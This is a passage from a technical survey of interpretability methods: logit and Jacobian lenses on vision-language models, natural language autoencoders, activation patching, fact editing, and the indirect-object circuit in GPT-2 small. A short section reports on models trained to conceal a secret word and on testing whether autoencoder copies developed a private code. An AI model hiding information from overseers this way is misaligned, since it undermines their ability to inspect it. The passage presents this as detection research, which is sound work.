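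Neo and colleagues then applied the logit lens to the image tokens. In 170 images with larger objects, they measured what share of the tokens covering an object decoded to its name. The average was 23.7% in the best layer for each image, typically around the 26th of 33. Some tokens decoded to something more specific than the object's name, such as patches of a patterned sweater that gave "diam", presumably the start of "diamond", and "cross". The smaller Qwen2-VL-2B showed the same late peak, but only 6.5% of its tokens matched.

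The researchers were surprised that the lens worked at all, given how LLaVA is trained. Still, even in the best layer, three quarters of the tokens over an object did not decode to its name. Some readings were also misleading. In a picture of several apples, background tokens decoded to numbers that looked like a count. Replacing those tokens did not change the model's description, and the numbers still appeared in the lens, so they may be a by-product of the language model's processing.

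The lens failed altogether in another kind of multimodal model. In *Rethinking Explainability in the Era of Multimodal AI*, Agarwal (2025) trained a graph-language model, which receives a network of linked items as a series of special tokens, to classify items in a standard dataset. In his example, the words decoded from the text tokens changed from layer to layer, as usual, but those decoded from the graph tokens stayed practically the same. Agarwal thinks this happens because such models aren't trained to predict the next token at graph positions. He takes it as evidence that methods built for text don't carry over to multimodal models.

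His explanation can't be complete, because LLaVA isn't trained to predict tokens at image positions either. CLIP's training on captions may explain the difference, since it may make LLaVA's image vectors easier for a language model to turn into words. The graph tokens may also have contained nothing that words could express, or the logit lens may have been the wrong tool for reading them.

Newer lenses suggest that poor readings of image tokens were often due to the lens used. *LatentLens* (2026) describes each image token by its nearest neighbours in a large collection of activations that the language model produced while reading ordinary text, rather than using the unembedding matrix. This comparison is more natural because the model's representation of a word changes as it passes through the layers and takes in context. Image tokens were interpretable at every layer across nine combinations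 of vision encoder and language model, and in one ready-made VLM.

*Using OCR Heads to Verbalize Image Semantics* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion with a different method. The researchers identified the attention heads that a VLM uses to read printed text in images, and combined their weights into one matrix. Multiplying an image token by this matrix before applying the logit lens gives meaningful words from layer 0, where the image enters the language model. This works for image content in general, not only for printed text. The researchers also used the matrix to edit what Qwen3-VL models represent about an image, so their evidence is not only correlational.

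*How Visual Representations Map to Language Feature Space in Multimodal LLMs* (2025) also looks for an alternative to the unembedding matrix. It connects CLIP to a frozen language model and compares image tokens with features that other researchers had extracted from that model's activations on text.

These results change the interpretation of the LLaVA experiment. Object names appear late under the logit lens, which shows when image tokens take on the format of output words, but the language model may have had the information much earlier.

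### Splitting up CLIP's image vector

CLIP doesn't predict words, so the logit lens doesn't work on it. But CLIP embeds captions in the same vector space as images, so captions can take the place of a vocabulary. *Interpreting CLIP's Image Representation via Text-Based Decomposition* (Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt, 2023) uses captions this way.

They studied versions of CLIP whose image encoder is a transformer, so its output is a sum, as in a language model. The image vector comes from one extra token, the class token, to which each attention head adds information from the image patches. The researchers found that the MLP layers and the early attention layers contribute little directly to the final vector. This leaves, approximately,

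image vector ≈ Σ c(layer, head, position)

where each c is what one head in the last few layers adds from one position. Every term lies in the shared space, so researchers can compare it with the vector for any piece of text.

Adding up the terms over positions gives the contribution of each head. To name a head, the researchers recorded its contribution for many images and ran an algorithm called TextSpan, which searches a large pool of short descriptions for the one whose text vector accounts for the most variation in the head's output. The algorithm then removes that direction and repeats the search on the remainder. The descriptions had an obvious common theme for some heads, such as colours, shapes, places or numbers of objects, but not for others.

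Summing over heads instead gives the contribution of each image position. Comparing these contributions with the text "dog" produces a map of where the dog is, and the researchers used such maps to outline objects without training for that task. They also used the head labels to correct a known error. In a dataset of birds, CLIP tends to rely on the background, and so mistakes a land bird pictured over water for a water bird. Removing the heads whose descriptions concerned places made CLIP considerably more accurate on such cases.

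That improvement is evidence that the labels are informative, since the researchers chose the heads by their descriptions. However, the method covers only what a head adds directly to the output, not its effects through later layers. The labels also depend on which descriptions are in the pool.

### The Jacobian lens

The Jacobian lens, which Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic introduced in 2026, addresses the logit lens's problem with coordinates. A Jacobian is a matrix of derivatives. In this case it gives the change in each coordinate of the final residual stream when a coordinate at an earlier layer ℓ changes slightly. The researchers compute these matrices on 1,000 stretches of text and average them:

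J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t

scores = W_U · norm(J_ℓ · h)

The average covers every position t and, for each t, every position t′ from t onward, so it includes an activation's effect on words the model might produce much later. Averaging over many texts separates what an activation generally disposes the model to say from its role in one sentence. The logit lens is the special case in which J_ℓ is the identity matrix.

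In the three-word example, the residual stream at layer 5 was (0.2, 1.0), and the logit lens gave "the". Suppose that, on average, the later layers swap the two coordinates and then double the first. Then J_ℓ · h = (2.0, 0.2), the scores are 4.0, 2.2 and 0.4, and "Paris" has the highest score.

Gurnee and colleagues tested the lens mainly on Claude Sonnet 4.5. When the model reads "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the word "spider" appears in the lens at intermediate layers, although it is in neither the prompt nor the answer. The researchers then swapped the directions for "spider" and "ant", and the model's answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 such two-step questions, these swaps produced the expected new answer 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and 54% in the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5.

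They also found clear cases of information that is present but not used. When they gave the model passages in Spanish, "Spanish" appeared in the lens output whatever the task. When they asked for a famous author in the passage's language, replacing "Spanish" with "French" changed the model's answer from Gabriel García Márquez to Victor Hugo. But when the task was to continue the passage, the same replacement had no effect, and the model kept writing in Spanish.

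The lens can also miss information that the model uses, so an empty reading doesn't show that the model lacks the information. When the model continues a text with lines of fixed width, it breaks its lines at about the right place, so it must keep track of their length. But numbers appear in the lens only when a question requires the model to state the length or reason with it.

The researchers conclude that the lens picks out a small set of concepts that the model can report and reason with. They call this set a "workspace", a term from a neuroscientific theory of consciousness. These concepts account for at most a tenth of the variance in the activations. In about the first third of the layers, the readings are mostly noise, and the researchers don't know whether the model or the lens is the cause. Each reading is a list of single tokens, so "blackmail" appears only as "black", and the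 list doesn't show how its entries are related. *A review of Anthropic's global workspace paper* points out that the method finds a computation's variables but reveals little about how the model computes them.

The Jacobian lens found intermediate steps more reliably than the logit lens on six sets of prompts where those steps were known, though the margin was modest on two of the sets. It also did better than the tuned lens, an older method that trains a correction for each layer to match the model's final output. The tuned lens tends to skip the intermediate steps and show the answer.

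An outside test on much smaller models found the opposite. *J-Lens a failed replication on GPT-2*, a forum post, reports that the logit lens outperformed the J-lens at all 11 layers tested in GPT-2 small and at 22 of 23 in GPT-2 medium. The choice of measure matters, because Gurnee and colleagues say their lens is worse than the logit lens at predicting the model's next token through most of the network. They don't regard this as a defect, since they designed it to show intermediate steps. They also say they don't know whether small models have a comparable workspace, and so far the evidence for the method comes mainly from large models.

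### Jacobian lenses on images

In Gurnee and colleagues' example, a model recognises a face drawn with typed characters. Others soon tried the method on real images. *Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales* (2026) describes an experiment on GLM-5.2, a language model with 743 billion weights. The researchers connected it to a vision encoder through a projector with 50 million weights, and trained only the projector. They wanted to know whether the language model recognises objects itself or merely translates concepts supplied by the vision side.

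The two lenses gave different results for a picture of a dog on grass. With the logit lens, the patches showing the dog began to decode to "dog" only in the middle layers, which suggests that the language model gradually recognises it. With the Jacobian lens, the same patches decoded to "dog" from layer 12, while the grass patches decoded to "grass". Over the same layers, image tokens moved towards the region that text tokens occupy. The cosine similarity between the average image token and the average text token rose from 0.02 at the input to 0.46 at layer 12 and 0.91 at layer 77.

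This supports the view that the vision side supplies the concept, as the reading-head experiments also suggest. The Jacobian lens applies the same matrix to every token, so it can't do much recognising by itself. But the language model may still do part of the recognising, because the lens summarises what the later layers will do with a token, and the earlier layers have already processed that token by layer 12.

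*Reading into VLM hallucinations using the Jacobian lens*, another forum post, applies the lens to a common error. LLaVA-1.5-7B often answers "yes" when asked whether an object is in a picture, even if it isn't. According to the post, the model's activations seem to contain the information that the object is absent. When the author rephrased the question as a choice, such as "is this a lamp or a dog?", the model's answers were almost perfect. If so, the error comes from how the model answers yes/no questions rather than from missing visual information. *Seeing or Knowing?* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) draws the same distinction in multimodal models more generally, testing separately whether visual information is available inside the model and whether the model follows it when it conflicts with what the model learned from text.

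Other researchers have adapted the method. *Probing the "Conscious" Mind* (2026) gives image and text tokens equal weight in the average, and defines a second lens that carries the derivatives back through the projector into the image encoder, so words can describe activations there too. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) uses Jacobian-lens directions to compare separate language and vision models. It finds that the directions agree approximately up to a rotation, so concepts are arranged similarly in both kinds of model even though the individual directions differ.

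*Decoder-as-a-Probe* (2026) treats the whole language model as one linear map from image tokens to the answer to a fixed question, such as an object's colour. It also points out that a language model's response to a change in an image token can resemble a smoothed step, flat in most places and steep in between. This is a problem for all these methods, because a derivative measured on one image is then a noisy estimate of the overall effect.

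### Natural language autoencoders

A list of words can't express a thought such as "the user is probably a Russian speaker writing in English". Natural language autoencoders, another Anthropic method, produce whole paragraphs. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train two copies of the model under study. The first, the verbaliser, receives an activation in place of a word embedding and writes a description of it. The second, the reconstructor, sees only this description and tries to reproduce the activation. Training reduces the average squared error

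‖h − reconstructor(verbaliser(h))‖²

The idea is that if an activation can be rebuilt from a description, the description must contain much of its information. This objective doesn't require the text to be readable, and in early experiments it sometimes became gibberish. The researchers therefore first train both copies on another Claude model's summaries of the preceding text. After this training, the reconstructions typically explain 30–40% of the variance in the activations. Reinforcement learning then raises this to 60–80% by rewarding the verbaliser for descriptions that lead to better reconstructions.

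The method helped explain a fault in an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, which sometimes answered English messages in another language. In one case it replied in Russian to a message that mentioned vodka. The descriptions referred to Russian well before that word, and the model still replied in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne". They suspected faulty training data, and found examples in which somebody had translated the prompt into English but left the response in the original language.

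Researchers can also edit a description to change the model's output. In one example, the descriptions indicated in advance that Claude Opus 4.6 was about to end a rhyme with "rabbit". The researchers rewrote a description to be about a mouse, ran both versions through the reconstructor, and added the difference between the two outputs to the model's activation. At sufficient strength, "rabbit" disappeared and the model most often ended the rhyme with "mouse" or "house", although the intervention worked only about half the time.

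The main weakness is that the descriptions contain false statements. For a text about Korean historical records, one description named a chronicle that the text did not mention. The rate of such errors stayed roughly constant during training. Claims were more often right when they concerned the general theme rather than specific details, or when they recurred at several neighbouring tokens. But the researchers could check only claims about the input text. They had nothing to check claims about what the model is "thinking" against, and the verbaliser, itself a large language model, could infer things that the activation doesn't contain. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend using the descriptions to form hypotheses and testing these by other means.

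They also checked whether the two copies had developed a private code. Paraphrasing the descriptions or translating them into French made the reconstructions only slightly worse, so most of the information is in the ordinary meaning of the text. But the training rewards text for identifying an activation, not for explaining it. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) makes this objection in its title.

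Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, independently tested the method on four models from three families, with largely positive results. When they added and subtracted activations, as in the "king" and "queen" example, the descriptions mostly named the expected result. They also tested models trained to conceal a secret word. Describing the difference between each model's activations and those of the original model revealed the word in most cases.

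Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained and tested their autoencoders on text and report no experiments on images. The computation required would be an obstacle to using them on images. For Gemma-3-27B, an open model of moderate size, the reinforcement learning alone took a day and a half on 16 high-end processors. Each description takes about 500 tokens, so describing all 576 image tokens for one picture in LLaVA at one layer would take nearly 300,000 tokens.

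## Activation patching: finding which parts cause an output

To find out whether a model uses the information in an activation, researchers have to change the activation, as Kantamneni and Tegmark did with the numbers in GPT-J. Activation patching, also called causal tracing or interchange intervention, is the general form of this test. Researchers overwrite an activation in one run of a model with the corresponding activation from a run on a different input. They repeat this across components to find which ones matter for a particular behaviour.

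### The algorithm

*Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) describes three runs. Suppose a model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris".

1. Clean run: run the model on "The Eiffel Tower is in" and save its activations.
2. Corrupted run: run it on "The Colosseum is in", which should give "Rome".
3. Patched run: repeat the corrupted run, but overwrite one activation, such as the output of one MLP layer, with the saved one. The later layers then compute as usual.

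If "Paris" gains on "Rome", the copied activation carries something about the Eiffel Tower that affects the answer. The usual measure uses the model's word scores, which are called logits:

LD = logit("Paris") − logit("Rome")

share restored = (LD_patched − LD_corrupted) / (LD_clean − LD_corrupted)

A share of 0 means that the patch did nothing, and 1 means that it brought back the whole difference. With invented numbers:

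| Run | Paris | Rome | LD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 16 | 12 | 4 |
| Corrupted | 11 | 15 | −4 |
| Patched | 14 | 12 | 2 |

The share restored is (2 + 4) / (4 + 4) = 0.75.

*How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) recommends starting with large pieces, such as the whole residual stream at one layer and position, then moving to single heads or neurons. Path patching, a refinement of the method, lets the change reach only one chosen later component, which helps researchers work out whole circuits.

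Ablation is a cruder test, in which researchers set an activation to zero or to its average over many inputs. Neo and colleagues used the average when they replaced LLaVA's image tokens. An activation may carry several kinds of information at once, and ablation removes them all. In "The Colosseum is in", it might carry the landmark, the language of the sentence and the fact that a location comes next. Patching from "The Louvre is in" changes only the landmark, while patching from an Italian translation changes only the language. But patching can find only components whose output differs between the two prompts. With one prompt about Angela Merkel and another about Joe Biden, it can't find a component that raises the scores of all country names equally.

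### Restoring and corrupting

The procedure above restores a clean activation in a corrupted run. Researchers can also do the opposite, copying a corrupted activation into a clean run to see whether the answer breaks. Restoring tests whether an activation is sufficient to bring the answer back, and corrupting tests whether it is necessary to keep it. Heimersheim and Nanda stress that these are different questions. Suppose that a component C produces the answer using input from A and B:

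| Experiment | C needs both A and B | C needs only one of them |
|---|---|---|
| Restore A alone | No effect | Answer returns |
| Corrupt A alone | Answer breaks | No effect |

Either experiment on its own can therefore miss a component that matters.

Their other example is a toy circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", where a neuron combines the two words and raises the score for "Prize". Restoring the neuron's clean output brings back the answer because that output already reflects both words, but restoring only the head's output does not, because "Peace" is still corrupted. The head's role is revealed only by the opposite experiment, in which corrupting its output during a clean run disrupts the answer.

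### Where a language model recalls a fact

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, used patching to look for where a language model stores facts. They tested GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion weights, on 1,000 factual prompts such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", which should produce "Seattle". They corrupted each prompt by adding random noise to the embeddings of the subject's tokens. This lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average.

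Restoring activations had a large effect in two places. One was the end of the prompt in the late layers, which is unsurprising because the model produces its answer there. The other was the subject's last token in the middle layers, where restoring the residual stream at layer 15 brought back 8.7 points. Restoring MLP outputs at that token had a peak effect of 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention. Meng and colleagues proposed that the middle MLP layers take in a representation of the subject and add memorized facts about it, which attention later copies to the end of the prompt. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) reports the same two sites in all four models it tested, though with a weaker peak in the diffusion models.

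Meng and colleagues then tested their proposal by editing the weights. Their method, ROME, treats the second matrix W of an MLP layer as a lookup table, in which a key vector k stands for the subject and the output W·k contains what the model recalls about it. To move the Space Needle to Paris, they searched for an output v that makes the model answer "Paris", and changed the matrix to

W_new = W + (v − W·k)(C⁻¹k)ᵀ / ((C⁻¹k)ᵀk)

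Multiplying W_new by k gives exactly v. The matrix C summarises the keys that occur in ordinary text, and including it limits the disturbance to other entries. On a standard test, 99.8% of edits produced the new answer.

Successful edits turned out to be weak evidence that patching had found where the facts were. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) compared the patching effect at a layer with the success of a ROME edit at the same layer, using 652 facts known to GPT-J. If patching had found the stored fact, edits should have worked best where the effect was large. The correlation was −0.13 at layer 6, the layer usually edited, and close to zero at most others. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variance in edit success, and adding the patching results raised this only to 94.8%. Patching was hardly more useful for predicting how well a fact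 could be erased or strengthened.

They tentatively suggest that many layers could store a given fact and only some happen to do so. Information builds up in the residual stream over many layers, so an edit at one layer can override what the others add. In their view, patching shows where information about a fact is present during a run, but not necessarily where to intervene to change it. A successful edit is therefore weak evidence that a patching experiment found the right place.

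### How the corruption and the metric change the result

Zhang and Nanda repeated the factual-recall experiment on GPT-2 XL with 145 pairs of prompts, comparing two ways of corrupting the subject: adding noise to it and swapping it for another subject. The peak effect in the middle MLP layers was two to five times as high with noise as with swapping. Part of the peak also came from restoring several adjacent layers together, as Meng and colleagues had done. The joint effect was 1.4 to 1.75 times the sum of the layers' separate effects, and the peak was fairly weak when layers were restored one at a time.

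Noise may exaggerate or blur results because it puts a model into states that didn't occur in training. Zhang and Nanda looked for signs of this in sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to". On clean sentences, the heads that copy the answer gave "Mary" an average attention weight of 0.58. When the second "John" was swapped for "Mary", making "John" the right answer, the heads behaved the same way with the names reversed. When noise was added to that token instead, the heads gave one name 0.26 and the other 0.21, so the noise had disrupted the mechanism as well as removing the information. On some arithmetic tasks, swaps also gave a sharper peak than noise. Zhang and Nanda recommend swaps wherever a suitable substitute exists, but they don't conclude that results obtained with noise are false.

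The choice of metric also affects the results. With swapped subjects, the total effect at the subject's last token was 4.33 times the effect at its middle tokens when measured by probability, but only 1.22 times when measured by logit difference. So the last token's special importance depends partly on the metric that Meng and colleagues chose.

Probability distorts the effects of patches because it isn't proportional to logits. If a model has only two possible answers, raising the logit difference by 2 lifts the right answer from 0.2% to 1.8% when the difference starts at −6, but from 27% to 73% when it starts at −1. Probability can also hide components that work against the right answer. In one of Zhang and Nanda's experiments, corruption had already lowered the right answer's probability to 3%, so no patch could lower it by more than 3 percentage points. As a result, they missed a head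 known to suppress the answer when they measured probability, but found it when they measured the logit difference.

The logit difference can also mislead because it can improve when a patch merely damages the model. In the worked example above, half of the improvement came from a lower score for "Rome", which such damage could have caused. Heimersheim and Nanda trust this metric most, but advise checking the scores of the individual answers too.

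### Corrupting an image

In text, a researcher can replace "Eiffel Tower" with "Colosseum" without changing the other words. An image has no comparable unit, because one object may cover dozens of patches and influence other patches. In early 2025, Lin and colleagues still described the use of causal tracing on multimodal models as relatively limited.

Palit, Pandey and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Vision-Language Mechanistic Interpretability*, adapted the noise method to BLIP, a VLM. In BLIP, a question encoder receives image information through cross-attention and passes its output to a decoder that writes the answer. They corrupted all 577 vectors from the image encoder with random noise, then restored one state at a time. They used questions about colour because BLIP answered 80% of these correctly.

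Across 200 questions, only the last of the question encoder's 12 layers and the last three decoder layers had much effect. Palit and colleagues suggested that BLIP might process the image and the question separately until the end, or that the last layers might override earlier ones. They also had to tune the noise, because patching became trivial if it was too weak, and no single patch could restore the answer if it was too strong.

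Golovanevsky, Rudman and colleagues (2024), in *What Do VLMs NOTICE?*, replaced the noise with matched pairs of images. One image might show a puppy lying on grass, and the other a goat lying on grass. The model had to choose between two answers, and the researchers patched activations from the run on one image into the run on the other. Other pairs came from datasets of facial expressions and of objects in different states, such as modern and old buildings. They applied this procedure, which they call NOTICE, to BLIP and LLaVA-1.5.

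With matched pairs, the early and middle MLP layers had large effects. When the researchers used noise instead, only the last layer had a large effect, as in the earlier BLIP study. This suggests that the noise produced the pattern that Palit and colleagues had tried to explain. Golovanevsky and colleagues argue that their result is more plausible because middle layers also matter in language models, but that assumes the two kinds of model work alike. Better evidence comes from a second set of pairs, which they made by having Stable Diffusion repaint part of a picture. These gave much the same result as the pairs of photographs, which can differ in background as well as subject.

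They also patched single attention heads and found some that mattered in every task. One of BLIP's cross-attention heads links a word to the image region that shows it, and another attends away from that region. A third reduces attention to uninformative image patches that would otherwise get an extremely large share of it. In LLaVA, most of the heads that mattered under both image and text corruption did only this kind of filtering. The patching is evidence that these heads affect the answer, but the descriptions of their roles come from attention maps.

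Researchers have since found other ways to make pairs:

- *Pathways of Visual Information Flow in Vision-Language Models* (2026) mirrors each image, so that the answer changes from "left" to "right", and keeps only pairs for which the model gets both versions right.
- *V-SEAM* (2025) edits particular objects, attributes or relations in an image, and *Believing Is Seeing* (2026) also compares an image with an edited copy.
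- *Vision-Default, Prior-Override* (2026) keeps a recoloured image the same and changes the prompt, which asks the model to rely either on what it sees or on what it already knows.

*Cross-modal Information Flow in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2024) leaves the image intact and instead blocks attention between image and text positions at chosen layers. It finds that visual information enters the representation of the question in the lower and middle layers, first in a general form and then in a more targeted one. *Dual-Pathway Circuits of Object Hallucination in Vision-Language Models* (2026) still uses noise, adding it to every image token in four families of VLM.

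### Where LLaVA retrieves facts about pictured things

Suppose a user shows LLaVA a photograph of the Space Needle and asks, "Which city is this building located in?" The model has to recognise the building and then recall its city. *Understanding Information Storage and Transfer in Multi-modal Large Language Models* (Basu, Grayson and colleagues, 2024) investigated where in the model this recall happens.

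The researchers first added noise to the image tokens, but there were so many (576) that restoring a few layers could not recover the answer. They therefore left the image unchanged and edited the question, replacing "this building" with "Taj Mahal" so that the model could answer without using the image. They then restored activations from the run with the original question and measured how far the probability of the original answer, "Seattle", recovered.

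The MLPs in layers 1 to 4 had the largest effects in LLaVA-7B. In Vicuna, the language model inside it, those in layers 4 to 7 had the largest effects on text-only versions of the questions. Restoring a single layer produced an effect in LLaVA, while at least five had to be restored at once in Vicuna. Basu and colleagues conclude that LLaVA retrieves facts earlier than a language model does.

Basu and colleagues also measured attention to see how the image reaches these layers. In the first attention layer, the words "this building" attended mostly to the last 36 or so image tokens, regardless of the dataset. In LLaVA's 24-by-24 grid, these tokens cover the bottom row and a half of the picture. This is hard to reconcile with Neo and colleagues' finding that removing the tokens over and around an object harms performance most. However, the two studies used different tasks, and Basu and colleagues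 did not remove the last tokens to test whether the answer depended on them.

As a further test, they edited one early MLP layer to correct about 450 questions that LLaVA had got wrong. The average probability of the right answer rose from 0.07 to 0.82, and accuracy on unrelated questions fell by 1.5%. Edits to early layers worked better than edits to later ones. Such edits are useful in practice, but given the results of Hase and colleagues, their success doesn't establish that the facts were stored in the edited layer.

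The choice of corruption is a more serious problem. The two runs use the same picture but different words in the question, so the experiment may partly show where LLaVA processes those words. *Where Identity Lives* (2026) compares image and text corruption using questions about people. Swapping the photograph produced MLP effects that peaked over the image tokens in the middle layers, while swapping the person's name produced effects that peaked over the name in the early layers. The researchers add that patching can't distinguish a layer that stores a person's identity from one that only passes it on.

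*Too Late to Recall* (2025) also conflicts with the idea that LLaVA retrieves facts unusually early. In three LLaVA models, the underlying language model used early MLP layers to recall facts about a named entity, but the VLM failed to use them when the entity was pictured. The study tested whether this caused the VLM's errors by copying MLP outputs from the language model into the VLM's early layers. Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B used the same early layers for pictures as for names. The location Basu and colleagues found may therefore be specific to their corruption method, and it may not apply to other VLMs.

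### When other components compensate

Even with well-chosen inputs, removing a component can have little effect because other components compensate. Researchers call this self-repair, or the Hydra effect. For example, language models have "backup" attention heads that do little until an ablation disables the heads that normally copy a name into the answer.

*The Hydra Effect* (2023) illustrates the problem with a simple equation. A component contributes x, which normally equals the correct value u, and a later component adds f:

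y = x + f(x, u)

In self-repair, f is 0 when x = u and becomes u otherwise. If a researcher sets x to 0, the output y is still u, so the component appears to do nothing, although it normally supplies the whole answer. An ablation also shows no effect if f = −x, because the later component cancels whatever the earlier one writes.

Compensation in real models is usually partial. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a figure of about 70% from the Hydra research. If a head adds 2 to the right answer's logit and its backups replace 1.4 of that after an ablation, the logit falls by only 0.6, or 30% of the head's contribution.

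Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, found related behaviour during ordinary runs. In five of seven families of open language models, each layer tended to undo part of what the previous layer had written. When the researchers doubled one layer's contribution, the next layer opposed it more strongly. When they removed the contribution, the next layer added something in the same direction, partly replacing it. They caution that complete removal puts a model into an unnatural state, and that this replacement may come from a separate self-repair mechanism.

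Researchers can partly work around compensation. They can restore a component in a corrupted run, which can reveal its effect even when a backup would hide its loss in a clean run. They can also disable the suspected backups at the same time, or compare the drop after an ablation with the amount the component adds directly to the answer's logit. Disabling backups requires knowing which components they are, and removing components one at a time may not reveal them.

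## Circuits of attention heads, in text and in images

Patching can show that an attention head affects an answer. To describe a circuit, researchers must also find which earlier components the head depends on and which later ones use its output.

### Induction heads

The simplest circuit that spans two layers consists of two attention heads, which together continue a repeated sequence. Suppose the text so far is "cat sat down. cat". The circuit raises the score of "sat", because "sat" followed "cat" the first time. It works in three steps:

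1. In an earlier layer, a previous-token head attends from each position to the one before it. At "sat", it adds a vector for "cat" to the residual stream, which now records both the current token and its predecessor.
2. In a later layer, an induction head computes a query from the second "cat" and compares it with keys that reflect each position's predecessor. The best match is at "sat", so the head attends there.
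3. The induction head copies the token it attends to, which raises the score of "sat".

A single head could match the second "cat" with the first, but it would then copy "cat".

The rule works for any tokens, so researchers can test it on random sequences. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) gave GPT-2 small 100 random tokens followed by the same 100 tokens. Knowledge of English doesn't help with such a sequence, but two of the model's heads attended to the right tokens and raised those tokens' scores.

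*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) makes the broader claim that these heads play a major role in in-context learning, a model's ability to pick up a pattern from its prompt without any change to its weights. Later experiments support this for artificial sequences. In *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025), removing all the induction heads reduced models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion weights to chance performance, while a model with 3 billion weights did much worse but stayed above chance. Removing the same number of other heads had little effect. In *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025), Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues found that in a simplified transformer, the training time needed for an induction head to appear grows with the square of the input length.

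### The indirect-object circuit in GPT-2 small

Wang and colleagues focused mainly on a larger circuit in GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers with 12 attention heads each. One test sentence opens with "When Mary and John went to the store" and breaks off after "John gave a drink to". The model should continue with "Mary", the indirect object. Across 100,000 such sentences, it scored the correct name higher than the other name 99.3% of the time, with an average logit difference of 3.56.

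A simple rule solves the task: find the names, discard the one that occurs twice, and output the other. The researchers found 26 heads that together carry out something like this rule and sorted them into seven classes.

| Class | Heads | Active at | Attends mainly to | What it adds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous-token | 2 | "went" | first "John" | a record that "John" came before |
| Duplicate-token | 3 | second "John" | first "John" | a signal that the name is a repeat, and where it first stood |
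| Induction | 4 | second "John" | "went" | the same signal by another route |
| S-inhibition | 4 | last token | second "John" | a signal that turns the name movers' attention away from "John" |
| Name mover | 3 | last token | "Mary" | a higher score for "Mary" |
| Negative name mover | 2 | last token | "Mary" | a lower score for "Mary" |
| Backup name mover | 8 | last token | varies | little, unless the name movers are missing |

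Here the induction heads help to mark a name as repeated, rather than predicting the next token as they usually do. Knowing what a head does in one task therefore isn't enough to know what it does in another.

The S-inhibition heads ("S" is for the sentence's subject, John) pass on two kinds of information: which name to avoid and which position to avoid. To separate them, Wang and colleagues patched in these heads' outputs from sentences with other names or a different word order. The results roughly fit

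logit difference ≈ 2.31·p + 0.99·t

where p is 1 for the original position signal and −1 for a reversed one. Similarly, t is 1 for the original name signal, −1 for a reversed one and 0 for an unrelated name. With both reversed, the formula gives −3.30 and the measured value was −3.16, so the model preferred "John". The position signal matters more. It is a pointer: it carries the location of a piece of information instead of the information itself.

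### Path patching

Ordinary patching measures a head's effect through everything that comes after it. Wang and colleagues introduced path patching to measure a single connection. The method takes a sentence, a version of it with three unrelated names, a sender head, and a receiver, such as the name movers' queries. It then proceeds as follows:

1. Run the model on both sentences and save the activations.
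2. Run the original sentence again, giving the sender its output from the altered sentence. Hold every other head at its original output, but let the MLP layers recompute.
3. Save the queries that the receiver would compute from this input.
4. Run the original sentence a last time, inserting only those queries, and measure the fall in logit difference.

The researchers worked backwards from the output. They first took the final residual stream as the receiver and found the name movers and the negative name movers. Given a name to attend to, each name mover put that name among its five highest-scoring tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. The researchers then took the name movers' queries as the receiver and found the S-inhibition heads. Finally, they took the S-inhibition heads' values as the receiver and found the duplicate-token and induction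 heads.

Path patching measures the effect of each connection, but researchers still have to work out what information the connection carries. Like ordinary patching, it misses information that both sentences share. Because it holds the other heads fixed, it also misses any influence that travels through an intermediate head. *Localizing Circuits for Deductive Reasoning Traces in Large Language Models* (2026) uses a variant that doesn't hold the other heads fixed, so it measures the total effect of one head on another.

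### Is the circuit the right one?

Wang and colleagues tested their circuit on three criteria. For each, they removed heads by replacing the heads' outputs with averages over sentences with three unrelated names. F(C) is the average logit difference when only circuit C is left intact, and F(M) is the average logit difference for the whole model.

A circuit C is faithful to a model M if the difference in their performance, |F(M) − F(C)|, is small. This difference was 0.46 for the full circuit, which kept 87% of the model's performance. But a simpler circuit, without the backup heads and negative name movers, came within 0.1 of the model's performance, so a circuit can score well on faithfulness while omitting heads that the model uses.

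Completeness is meant to catch such omissions. Suppose a model has two identical circuits and needs only one. An explanation that includes only the first is faithful, but if a researcher removes that circuit's heads from both the explanation and the model, the explanation is empty while the model still works. A complete circuit should therefore stay similar to the model whichever set of heads K the researcher removes from both, so |F(C without K) − F(M without K)| should always be small. It was small for random sets and for whole classes of heads. But when the researchers searched for the worst sets, they found differences of up to 3.09, or 87% of the original logit difference, which shows that the circuit is incomplete.

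Minimality requires every head in the circuit to affect the result, at least after some others are removed. All 26 heads met this criterion, though some changed the result by only about 1%.

The backup heads show why completeness is hard. When the researchers removed all three name movers, the logit difference fell by only 5%. The account also leaves out the MLP layers. Removing any single layer other than the first did little harm, but GPT-2 small couldn't do the task when all the later ones were removed together.

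The circuit did lead to a correct prediction. If the model works by detecting repeated names, repeating "Mary" should cause errors. Adding "Mary had a good day" between the two clauses raised the share of cases in which the model preferred the wrong name from 0.7% to 23%, whereas with an extra mention of "John" the share was 0.4%. The researchers concede that someone could have found these examples without knowing the circuit.

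### Automated search

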